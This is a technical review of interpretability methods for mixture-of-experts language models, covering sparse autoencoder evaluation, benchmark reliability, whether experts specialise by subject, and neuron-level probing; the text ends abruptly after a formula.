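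A router saves a larger share of the total compute when a very wide dictionary is trained on an MoE model, because the model itself takes little compute to run for its size. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B up to layer 30 takes around 4 billion operations per token. Training a dense SAE with a million features on that layer adds about 26 billion by the same formula. Dividing the SAE among 64 dictionary experts would reduce the SAE's operations to 0.4 billion and the total from about 30 billion to a little over 4 billion. The dictionary would still have 4.3 billion weights, all of which have to fit in memory during training.

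## How to compare dictionaries trained at different points

Among dictionaries trained on MoE models, HobbyLM's SAE explains about 98% of the variance in the residual stream, the SAEs that Zhuo and colleagues trained explain 75% to 92% of the variance in a layer's output, and NR-SAE explains 52% of the variance in single experts' outputs. These percentages can't be used to rank the dictionaries, because each is a share of a different total and the dictionaries also differ in size, sparsity and training data.

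### The target affects the score

A high explained variance can mean that the dictionary is good or that the target is easy to reconstruct. Suppose an MoE layer's output accounts for 2% of the variance of the residual stream after the layer and is uncorrelated with the rest. An SAE trained on the stream could miss this output completely, reconstruct everything else, and score 0.98. An SAE trained on the output itself that captured three-quarters of its variance would score only 0.75, although it would contain far more information about the layer.

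The score can change even when the dictionary stays the same. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for the small dense model Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths:

| Passage length | Variance in the largest direction | Explained variance, total | Explained variance outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 88% | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 512 tokens | 67% | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 2,049 tokens | 33% | 88.1% | 82.2% |

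The total score is almost ten points lower on the longest passages than on the shortest, while the score outside the largest direction is slightly higher. A likely reason is that very large activations tend to occur near the start of a passage, and a larger share of the tokens in short passages is near the start. In the Qwen-Scope dictionary for layer 30 of the dense Qwen3-8B with an L0 of 50, including the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations raises explained variance from about 72% to 93%.

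A layer's output contains nothing carried over from earlier layers, so it should usually have less of this easy variance. The exceptions are the early layers that create the very large activations. Zhuo and colleagues discarded layer outputs more than 20 times the average length during training. Even so, their SAE at layer 30 left more than three times as much variance unexplained as the one at layer 46, although they trained both in the same way. They point out that earlier work also found middle layers the hardest to reconstruct.

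Publishing a simple baseline next to each score would help. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a target varies most. If 32 of these directions explain 90% of the variance in one target and 20% in another, an SAE that scores 0.92 on the first adds much less than one that scores 0.52 on the second.

### Errors can cancel or add up

NR-SAE's score covers each expert's output separately, but the rest of the model receives only the sum of those outputs. A score computed on the sum can be very different. In this made-up example, two experts have equal gate weights, and the score is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared length of the true vector.

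| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A, output → reconstruction | (3, 1) → (3, 0) | (1, 3) → (0, 3) |
| Expert B, output → reconstruction | (3, −1) → (3, 0) | (1, −3) → (0, −3) |
| Score for each expert | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum, true → reconstruction | (6, 0) → (6, 0) | (2, 0) → (0, 0) |
| Score for the sum | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the dictionaries miss only the parts of the expert outputs that cancel when added together, whereas in the second they miss the only part that remains in the sum.

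In general, if $\epsilon_j = u_j - \hat u_j$ is the error for expert $j$, the squared error of the sum is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j g_j \epsilon_j \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_j g_j^2 \lVert \epsilon_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq l} g_j g_l\, (\epsilon_j \cdot \epsilon_l)$$

NR-SAE's training loss includes only the first term on the right. With eight experts, the total can be anywhere from zero to eight times that term. The squared length of the true sum splits in the same way, so the denominator of the score can also be anywhere from zero to eight times its own first term.

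If neither the outputs nor the errors were correlated between experts, NR-SAE would score about 52% on the sum too. If all eight outputs were identical, with equal gate weights and uncorrelated errors, the unexplained share would fall from 48% to 6%. But the second case in the table is also plausible, because each bank has only four active features. All eight banks might leave out the same small component of their experts' outputs, and those omissions would add up.

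Gemma 4 complicates the comparison further because it normalises the routed sum before adding it to the stream. If the normalisation divides a vector by its own size, as is usual, an estimate with the right direction but half the right length causes no error after normalisation, yet it would score only 0.75 on the measure in the table.

### Matching one budget unmatches another

A dictionary with $F$ features on a stream of width $d$ has about $2Fd$ parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. The routed experts in a layer have $3Nmd$ parameters if there are $N$ experts of $m$ neurons each, because each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 experts of 768 neurons and a stream of width 2,048, this is 0.60 billion parameters per layer. The last column compares the number of multiplications needed to score a dictionary's features with the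 number the selected experts perform on the same token.

| Dictionary | Parameters | Parameters in the layer's routed experts | Ratio | Scoring compared with running the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide Qwen-Scope SAE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.54 billion | 0.60 billion | 0.9 | 7.1× |
| Summed-output SAE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.3 billion | 0.60 billion | 7.1 | 57× |
| NR-SAE, Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.37 billion | 0.76 billion | 0.5 | 0.24× |

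The wide Qwen-Scope set for this model has 26 billion parameters across 48 layers, nearly as many as the model itself. Using SAEs like those of Zhuo and colleagues at every layer would require 206 billion parameters.

The summed-output SAEs have about 12 times as many parameters as NR-SAE, which is another reason not to attribute their higher scores to their placement.

Dictionaries trained at different points can't be matched on everything at once, because the designs use their features differently. For example, suppose one design is an SAE on the summed output of a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer, and the other has a separate bank of features for each of the layer's 128 experts. The layer routes each token to only eight experts, so the per-expert design computes a sixteenth of its stored features on each token.

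| Held equal | Summed-output SAE | Per-expert banks | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features stored | 131,072 scored per token | 8,192 scored per token | Arithmetic, 16 to 1 |
| Features scored per token | 8,192 stored | 131,072 stored | Parameters, 1 to 16 |
| Features stored and encoder arithmetic | 100 million training tokens | 1.6 billion training tokens | Training text, 1 to 16 |

The third comparison also requires running the language model on 16 times as much text, which may cost more than the dictionary saves.

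Matching L0 doesn't make the dictionaries directly comparable either. With 32 active features in total, the summed-output SAE can use all of them on one vector, while the per-expert banks use four on each of eight vectors. An SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct what all the earlier layers wrote, so perhaps only a few of its 32 features concern the layer being studied.

It is probably best to publish several comparisons, as Mudide and colleagues did when they matched Switch SAEs with dense SAEs first by compute and then by width. In *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. They did not match compute when they compared widths. They trained SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 features on the same number of tokens, so the widest used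 about 16 times as much training compute as the narrowest.

### Putting the reconstructions back into the model

A fair test would use one model, one layer and one collection of text:

1. Run the model and save the residual stream, the layer's input, the gate weights, each expert's output and their sum, all for the same tokens.
2. Train every type of dictionary on these tokens at several L0 values and from at least three random seeds, once with equal numbers of stored features and once with equal compute.
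3. Convert each dictionary's output into an estimate of the layer's summed output. An SAE or transcoder for the whole layer already produces one. Per-expert estimates first have to be multiplied by the real gate weights and added up.
4. On new text, replace the layer's real output with the estimate, let the rest of the model run, and measure how much the loss rises.

Autoencoders and transcoders need separate rankings even then, because prediction is the harder task.

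The last step should be to report the rise in loss as well as loss recovered, because loss recovered uses a different baseline at each placement. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5. Zeroing the whole residual stream raises it to 10.5, and zeroing one layer's output raises it to 2.6. If replacing either with a reconstruction gives a loss of 2.55, loss recovered is 0.994 for the stream and 0.5 for the layer, although the loss rises by 0.05 in both cases. Small baselines like the second are realistic for MoE layers, as Engmann and colleagues showed by removing experts from OLMoE's early layers.

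An SAE on the residual stream doesn't fit neatly into this test. Its reconstruction replaces what every earlier layer wrote, while the other dictionaries leave that part intact. One possible solution is to run the SAE twice. If $r$ is the stream just before the MoE layer adds its output $y$, and $D(\cdot)$ is the SAE's reconstruction, then

$$\hat y = D(r + y) - D(r)$$

is an estimate of the layer's output that a researcher can add to the real $r$. Errors that are the same in both reconstructions cancel. But the SAE's training data didn't include the stream at $r$, so it might do badly there, and nobody seems to have tried this.

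No one has run the full test. The papers on summed-output SAEs, whole-layer transcoders and per-expert dictionaries for MoE models do not even report loss recovered for their own dictionaries.

### Testing meaning and control

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features, so only one of SAEBench's eight metrics measures reconstruction. Another uses the usual procedure of having a language model describe a feature and then predict where it is active. A third measures absorption, using features for a word's first letter.

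Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to identify a known concept, such as a text's language or the profession of the person it describes. For each concept, the test picks the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a linear classifier on them alone. RAVEL copies some feature values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, this changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the city's language as French.

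Two other metrics measure how removing features affects classifiers. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse, for example, profession with gender, and measures how much removing the gender features reduces the confusion. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing the features for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. The eighth metric measures how well suppressing features makes a model forget biology without losing other knowledge.

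Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical L0 values. As dictionaries got wider, reconstruction and the scores for feature descriptions generally improved, but absorption got worse.

Some of the metrics are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran them five times on one SAE for the dense Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed of the test. The last column shows how much the scores from two single runs must differ for the difference to probably be more than noise.

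| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. Both can fall as an SAE trains for longer. On artificial activations built from known directions, a dictionary made of the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing was the most reliable metric, but similar SAEs were hard to tell apart even with it. On several of the other metrics, the best of four variants of one design was different for each of three training seeds. These results make the advantage of Matryoshka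 SAEs look less broad, since SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they did best.

The choice of features also affects the results. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by changing five features, chosen from the 50 whose removal did the most damage. In the dense Pythia-1.4B, this never worked. When they excluded features partly aligned with the dominant direction and chose again from the same dictionary, it worked 32% of the time. Any comparison between placements therefore needs a fixed rule for selecting features.

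### Adapting the tests to MoE layers

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on the residual stream, and some of their tests would be unfair to dictionaries trained elsewhere. If earlier layers have already computed that a review is positive, and the MoE layer adds nothing about sentiment, no dictionary for its output can do well on a sentiment probe. Each dictionary should therefore be judged by how close it comes to a ceiling for its placement. For sparse probing, the ceiling could be the accuracy of a classifier trained on the raw activation, and for RAVEL, the effect of swapping the whole activation between the two cities.

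Per-expert dictionaries raise two more problems. The router may send examples of one concept to several experts, so a probe limited to one feature would miss the examples sent to other experts. A probe with eight features would be fairer, but the single-feature score is still worth reporting. When a language model predicts from a feature's description where the feature is active, the negative examples should be tokens on which the same expert ran. Otherwise, if an expert receives mostly Java, the description "Java code" could score well for almost any feature in that expert's dictionary.

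No one appears to have published SAEBench results for an MoE model. Karvonen and colleagues used the dense models Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* scored 252 SAEBench SAEs from the first two. The closest equivalent is a probing test by Lasy and colleagues, who used a sparse description of the residual stream to predict which experts a router would select. The router's own choices serve as the correct answers, so the test needs no human labels. They compared SAE features with the largest coordinates of the stream and with the largest PCA components, keeping the number of active entries the same. The scores are F1 averaged over experts, where 1 is perfect.

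| Model and layer | Active entries | SAE features | Stream coordinates | PCA components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | 32 | 0.740 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | 128 | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 128 | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.494 |

At four of the five gpt-oss-20b layers tested, the SAE with 128 active entries did better than no dictionary, but at layer 16 it did clearly worse. A comparison of placements should therefore cover several layers.

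The Qwen-Scope dictionaries would be an easy place to start, because they are already on the residual stream and need no changes to the tests. Computing time shouldn't be a major obstacle. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) lists running times for six groups of SAEBench tests, which total about 54 minutes per SAE on Gemma 2 2B and 138 minutes on Gemma 2 9B, using two data-centre GPUs. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so the tests might take no longer on it than on Gemma 2 9B, provided that all its experts fit in memory.

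## Does an expert handle one subject or many unrelated features?

There are two ways to connect features with an expert, and they can give different answers. Input features are present before the layer runs and help predict whether the router will select the expert, while output features are the ones the expert writes. Suppose the router sends an expert both Java code and recipes, but gives it a small gate weight on the recipes, where other experts write nearly all of the output. This expert seems to handle two unrelated subjects if we look at its input features, but it looks like a Java expert if we look at its output features.

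The main disagreement in this area is between work on experts' inputs and work on their outputs. In the October 2026 version of *RouterInterp*, Lasy and colleagues studied inputs and concluded that experts handle many unrelated things, while Zhuo and colleagues studied outputs and found experts with recognisable themes.

### The two hypotheses

Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts. Lasy and colleagues call these categories micro-domains. Anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, for example, are micro-domains of medicine. Since there are more micro-domains than experts, some experts must take several, and there are two accounts of which ones go together:

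- **The Domain Specialisation Hypothesis.** An expert's micro-domains are related and add up to one coherent domain, such as medicine.
- **The Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis.** An expert's micro-domains are a collection of largely unrelated things, which share the expert much as unrelated concepts share neurons in superposition.

Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b handles many unrelated features. Its description covers bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the last syllables of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert responds to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

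Lasy and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect experts like these.

### The argument from interference

1. An expert has too few neurons to give every micro-domain its own, so micro-domains have to share.
2. Sharing does little harm when two micro-domains rarely occur together, because their signals then seldom interfere.
3. Unrelated micro-domains occur together less often than related ones.
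4. Training therefore rewards a router that sends unrelated micro-domains to the same expert.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) provides some support for steps 1 and 2, using very small MoE networks trained on artificial features. Features in different experts did not interfere, so each feature competed only with the others in its own expert. But these networks used less superposition than dense ones with the same number of parameters, and the difference grew with the number of experts. If the same is true of real experts, the router has less interference to avoid. The experiment can't test steps 3 and 4, because the artificial features occurred independently of each other, so none were more closely related than others.

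Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because interference happens on single tokens. The words "diode" and "resistor" appear in the same patents, but a token is rarely part of both. Features for the two words could therefore share an expert with about as little interference as features for "diode" and "bruise".

Step 4 leaves out a reason to keep related micro-domains together, which is that they may need the same computation. It also assumes that the router is free to separate them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that a router is a linear map, so for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

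$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Inputs that are close together must get similar scores, and therefore mostly the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that accounts for the directions in which real activations vary. In the five models they checked, similar activations always had similar scores, and dissimilar ones sometimes did too.

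So if related micro-domains have similar activations, the router will tend to send them to the same expert, however much they interfere with each other. It can also send unrelated micro-domains to that expert. An expert therefore probably handles several groups of related micro-domains, which is between the two hypotheses.

### The argument from load balancing

1. Training penalises the router for using experts unevenly within a batch.
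2. A small batch contains only a few subjects.
3. The router can then use all the experts evenly only by spreading each subject's tokens across them.
4. Every expert therefore ends up with pieces of many subjects.

The set of tokens over which training measures the balance matters here. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, explain that most open-source training frameworks measure it within a micro-batch, the handful of sequences that one processor handles at a time. The sequences in a micro-batch often all come from a single subject. Training can instead measure the balance over the global batch, which has hundreds of sequences.

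When Qiu and colleagues trained models with micro-batch balancing, experts were about equally busy on code, mathematics and literature, and no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in any of them. With global balancing, many experts received over 20% of the mathematics tokens. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. When all the inputs share a direction, the balancing loss pushes the router to ignore it, and in a batch about one subject, that direction may represent the subject. Their proof uses a simplified loss and assumes small router scores.

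The argument therefore works for models trained with micro-batch balancing, but it is little evidence about other models. Zhuo and colleagues found their themes in the Qwen3 family, which used global balancing according to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), a study of routing in models that also process images.

It's less clear how the argument applies to the two models that Lasy and colleagues studied. The argument depends on the number of subjects in a batch, and OLMoE's batches of four million tokens can each hold about a thousand documents of 4,000 tokens. Lasy and colleagues call these batches small because each is a tiny fraction of the training data, but that fraction doesn't determine how many subjects a batch contains. OLMoE may still have used micro-batch balancing, since its routing method comes from MegaBlocks, one of the frameworks that Qiu and colleagues list. OpenAI has not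 published the batch size for gpt-oss.

OLMoE's experts do specialise in subjects to some extent. Muennighoff and colleagues found one expert in the first layer that receives nearly every token from arXiv papers. In layer 7, they listed the tokens for which the router most often ranks each expert first. One expert's list is mostly religious words, another's is place names and nationalities, and a third's is words for family members. These lists leave out tokens for which the expert ranks second to eighth, so the same experts could also have other functions.

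Step 4 also doesn't establish that an expert's features are unrelated. An expert that handles closing brackets or verbs in text on every subject doesn't specialize in one subject, but it still has a coherent function.

### Predicting the router's choices

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues first checked whether SAE features contain the information that the router uses. As their probing test showed, these features usually predict the router's choices better than other sparse descriptions of the stream do. They also beat predictions from tokens alone, again by average F1:

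| Prediction based on | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

Always predicting that the router selects the expert would score about 0.22. The SAE result is good, especially because these SAEs read the residual stream before the layer's attention, so they don't capture what attention adds before the router runs. The result also shows that routing in gpt-oss-20b depends on much more than the token's identity.

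However, both hypotheses are compatible with accurate prediction. Lasy and colleagues find further support for their hypothesis in the number of features needed. At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the score is 0.185 when only one active feature is kept per token, 0.632 with 32 features, and 0.730 with all 128.

This experiment doesn't settle much either. The router selects four experts for each token, and one feature can hardly determine all four. An expert with a single narrow job may also depend on several features at once. For example, an expert for Java import statements might need one feature for Java, one for the top of a file and one for the word "import". The Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis instead concerns unrelated features that lead to the same expert on different occasions, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

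A simpler test without SAEs is more informative. Lasy and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection, including GitHub, arXiv and medical papers. For each expert $E$ and part $u$, they calculated

$$\frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)}$$

the share of the expert's tokens that come from that part, divided by the part's share of all tokens. If an expert handles an eighth of all tokens, this ratio can be at most 8, which would mean it received every token from that part. If experts specialised by part, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. In fact they cluster around 1, although a few experts have strong preferences for GitHub or arXiv.

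Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of the Pile are sources of text rather than subjects. But a Java expert should still be used much more on GitHub text than on other text, so this result is decent evidence that few experts in gpt-oss-20b specialise in a single subject.

### Counting an expert's subjects

The most direct test of the hypotheses starts with the 20 features that best explain each expert's selection. To find them, Lasy and colleagues use the margin by which expert $i$ makes the router's selection:

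$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the expert's router score and $\tau_i$ is the score it has to beat, the $k$-th highest among the other experts. The contribution of feature $f$ to this margin is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's activation and $d_f$ its decoder direction. If an expert makes the selection by 0.4 and a feature contributes 0.7, removing the feature would drop the expert from the selection. Lasy and colleagues average the positive contributions over tokens where the router selects the expert and subtract the average over tokens where it doesn't. This favours features that matter specifically when the expert runs. Each feature then goes to at most one expert, generally the one for which it scores highest.

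A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second, smaller model converted the descriptions into vectors. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorted these into about 50 clusters by meaning. The result for each expert is the number of clusters that its 20 features fall into:

| | Clusters per expert |
|---|---|
| One coherent domain, as Lasy and colleagues define it | 1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 15 | 10.8 |
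| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| 20 random features, 50 equal clusters | 16.6 |
| Every feature in a different cluster | 20 |

Experts are far from the first row, but they are also well below chance, so their features are more closely related than randomly selected ones. Lasy and colleagues mention both facts but conclude in favour of their own hypothesis. Several choices in the method affect how strongly the result supports that hypothesis.

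**The count ignores how many features each cluster contains.** Suppose 9 of an expert's 20 features are in one cluster and the other 11 are scattered at random. The expected count is then

$$1 + 49\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{11}\right) \approx 10.8$$

which is exactly the OLMoE average. But 20 features drawn evenly from 14 clusters would also give about 10.8. The first expert has a clear main theme and the second has none. Publishing the share of features in each expert's largest cluster would distinguish them.

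**The count depends on the number of clusters.** With 10 clusters, the count expected by chance would be 8.8, and a count of 11 would be impossible. With 200, the count expected by chance would be 19.1. Predicting a count of one for a single-domain expert also assumes that each domain fits inside one cluster. If programming takes up 6 of the 50 clusters, an expert that handles only programming could score 6.

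**Real clusters differ in size.** If half of the features were in five clusters, the count expected by chance would fall from 16.6 to about 13.4, and the experts would look closer to random. Shuffling the selected features among the experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

**Each feature can belong to only one expert.** The router selects several experts at a time, so a feature that helps select one will often help select others. If three experts handle code, they have to divide the best code features, and their lists may fill up with weaker features unrelated to code, which would raise the count. The rule also keeps general features, such as those for punctuation, from appearing in every expert's list, which could lower the count. Nobody has published the count without this rule.

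**Grouping an expert's tokens by meaning may miss what they have in common.** Muennighoff and colleagues list "pills", "login", "Essay" and "password" among the tokens for one OLMoE expert. These words differ in meaning, but they all appear in web spam, which may be what the expert handles. Lasy and colleagues similarly suggest that experts may group tokens by the processing they need rather than by meaning.

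### Do longer lists make better explanations?

*RouterInterp* is also the name of a method for describing experts in words. It takes 45 features for each expert. For every feature, an explainer model sees passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router doesn't select it. The explainer then combines what it finds into one description, which may list several unrelated patterns. A scorer model uses the description to identify the expert's passages among 15 positive and 85 negative examples. The table gives the average F1 scores:

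| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Description from passages where the expert runs | 0.42 | not reported |
| Description from passages where its output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Herbst and colleagues use the method in the third row. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's lead over token lists is about 65%, compared with 57% in Lasy and colleagues' ICML abstract.

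The precision and recall figures fit the idea that experts have several separate functions. Descriptions written from passages alone had 81% recall but only 30% precision, while RouterInterp's had 64% recall and 47% precision. A single summary of an expert's passages therefore tends to be too broad, and organising the evidence by feature makes the description more specific.

But a more detailed description could help even when an expert handles one subject. A list of 20 medical patterns would probably predict when a medical expert is used better than the word "medicine" would. As RouterInterp includes more features, its descriptions grow steadily but the gains shrink. Going from 25 to 45 features adds about 90 tokens and raises the score by only about 0.03. Comparing descriptions of equal length would show how much of RouterInterp's lead comes from detail.

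The negative examples, passages in which the router never selects the expert, may also make the task easier. An expert in either model handles about an eighth of all tokens, so if the router selected it independently for each token, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would contain no tokens it handles. Such passages are probably unusual and very different from the text the expert handles.

### Themes on the output side

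The dominant sets that Zhuo and colleagues found look much more orderly. In each of the four experts they measured, a single theme covers most of the sampled features.

Expert 72 combines algorithms with fitness. No sensible domain contains both, which counts against the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis. But the expert doesn't clearly support the other hypothesis either, because if each theme formed a single cluster, it would score 2, much closer to 1 than to 11.

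Other experts are mixed too. By a rough count, 15 of the 128 labels combine subjects with no obvious connection, including "programming string manipulation and recipes" and "biblical references, fiction franchises and SVG path coordinates".

More experts may have several unrelated themes than the labels show, because the labelling procedure favoured labels with fewer themes. GPT-5.5 could use at most nine words per label. Its instructions described experts with several unrelated themes as "a few" and told it to drop the less prominent themes if they didn't fit. Lasy and colleagues instead told their explainer to merge similar patterns but never omit a distinct one for brevity. Some of the contrast between RouterInterp's long lists and these short labels therefore comes from the prompts.

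### How much of the disagreement is real?

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Lasy and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMoE-1B-7B, gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Experts per layer | 64 and 32 | 128 |
| Tokens per expert, on average | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Layer for the main result | 15 of 0–15; 20 of 0–23 | 30, out of 48 layers |
| Features describe | The stream before the layer | The layer's output |
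| Features examined per expert | 20 | Up to 2,000 |
| Experts per feature | At most one | Up to five |
| Main summary | Number of clusters | Share on one theme, or a short label |

An expert in gpt-oss-20b handles twice the share of text that one in Qwen3-30B-A3B does, so it can't be as narrow on average. Qwen3's global balancing should also encourage experts to specialise by subject. These differences alone could mean that each finding is correct for its own model.

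Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's later layers choose experts based more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read. Wang and colleagues found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon until the model began to write its answer. Late layers may therefore be a poor place to look for experts that specialise in the input's subject.

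The 20% threshold for dominant sets excludes features in which an expert plays only a minor part. The input-side method can count such a feature if it helps explain the router's choices, even if the expert then adds little to the output. The same expert could therefore have many input features but a single theme in its output.

An expert with 9 of 20 features on one theme would have a theme share of 45%, not far below the 59% that Zhuo and colleagues report for their arithmetic expert. Such an expert would also be consistent with a cluster count of 10.8, so the two summaries might come from rather similar experts.

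One disagreement could remain after all these adjustments. Lasy and colleagues argue that even an expert the router often selects for Spanish would have many other roles, and that Spanish would be only a small fraction of its work on varied text. But if the four experts that Zhuo and colleagues measured are typical, most of an expert's work belongs to its main theme. These claims can't both be true of the typical expert in a given layer if both define an expert's work the same way.

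### Both measures on one layer

The way to find out is to apply both methods to the same layer of the same model. Layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B is the obvious choice because researchers have already released dictionaries for both sides. Zhuo and colleagues have published their SAE for the layer's output, and Qwen-Scope includes one for the stream after the layer before, which is what the input-side method needs. (Qwen Team trained its SAE on the base model, so it would need checking if the output SAE came from the instruction-trained version.)

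For each of the 128 experts, a researcher would select equal numbers of input and output features, once with the one-expert rule and once without it. One explainer should describe all the features using the same prompt, and the researcher should then cluster both sets together at several resolutions. The main result would be the weighted share of each expert's features that fall in its largest cluster. The researcher would weight input features by their effect on the expert's selection and output features by how much the expert writes to them. Shuffling features among the experts would give the chance level.

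The Domain Specialisation Hypothesis would be right about this layer if, for most experts, the largest cluster had most of the weight on both the input and output sides. The Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis would be right if the weight were widely scattered on both sides. If the weight were scattered on the input side but concentrated on the output side, the router would be selecting each expert for many reasons, but the expert would matter mainly for one of them. If the weight were concentrated on the input side but scattered on the output side, each expert would be receiving one kind of text and doing many different things with it.

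Repeating the test on gpt-oss-20b would show whether the answer depends on the model. Arditi's SAEs for that model already cover the input side, so the test would need only one new dictionary, for a layer's output.

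## Are expert neurons clear enough to do without a dictionary?

Training a dictionary is worthwhile only if the model's own units are hard to read. Herbst and colleagues argue that the units in MoE models are mostly readable. An expert runs on only some of the tokens, so each of its neurons should be less likely to represent several concepts. If the neurons are clear and the router sends the expert related tokens, researchers could describe the whole expert in a sentence and skip the dictionary.

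### Probing with a few neurons

To test the claim about neurons, Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which measures how well a handful of neurons can identify a known concept, such as "this token is in the denominator of a LaTeX fraction". For each neuron $h_i$, they compare its average activation on tokens with and without the concept:

$$a_i = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_i \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid \text{concept absent}]\,\big|$$

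They keep the $k$ neurons with the largest difference and train a linear classifier on those alone. This $k$ is unrelated to the number of experts that run. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the concept more or less has its own neuron. If the score keeps rising with $k$, the concept is spread over many neurons.

They probed six dense and six MoE models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX structures, 20 code structures and 10 properties of the token's spelling, such as containing a digit. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, half of them positive. In the MoE models, they probed every expert in every layer, using only the tokens routed to that expert. For each concept and each $k$, they reported the best layer and, in MoE models, the best expert.

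A single neuron from an MoE model often came close to the best possible F1 score, while the dense models needed more neurons to reach similar scores. OLMoE-1B-7B scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many total parameters and seven times as many active ones. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored higher than its dense counterparts, but its neurons were less clear than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as routing becomes sparser.

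### The best of six thousand experts

The best of many candidates will look good even if none of them is special. OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. Qwen3's experts also have much smaller test sets, because an average expert receives only a sixteenth of the 5,000 tokens and a quarter of those are used for testing.

The last column gives the highest score that chance would typically produce if every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 0.80, with no layer or expert better than any other. This is a calculation for comparison, not a result from the paper, and it assumes that the best expert is chosen by test score. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for making the choice.

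| Model | Layers or experts to choose from | Test tokens for each, on average | Best score by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 36 | 1,250 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 312 | 0.86 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 0.95 |

Luck alone would therefore put MoE models ahead of dense ones and sparser MoE models ahead of Mixtral, which is the pattern in the paper. It would also make the gap largest at $k = 1$, where the true scores are lowest and chance can raise them most. Real experts differ, so some of the advantage is probably genuine, but the published scores aren't enough to tell how much. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this problem.

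The comparison within the OLMo family isn't evidence that the typical neuron is clearer in OLMoE. It matches total parameters, but OLMoE has about 1,049,000 neurons and OLMo-7B about 352,000, so OLMoE has about three times as many chances of containing a good detector. The larger number could still be useful to someone looking for a detector.

### What the router has already done

Using only the tokens that reach an expert changes the task as well. The 5,000 tokens are evenly balanced, but an expert's share of them may not be. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens an expert receives are positive, a classifier that always answers yes has an F1 score of

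$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

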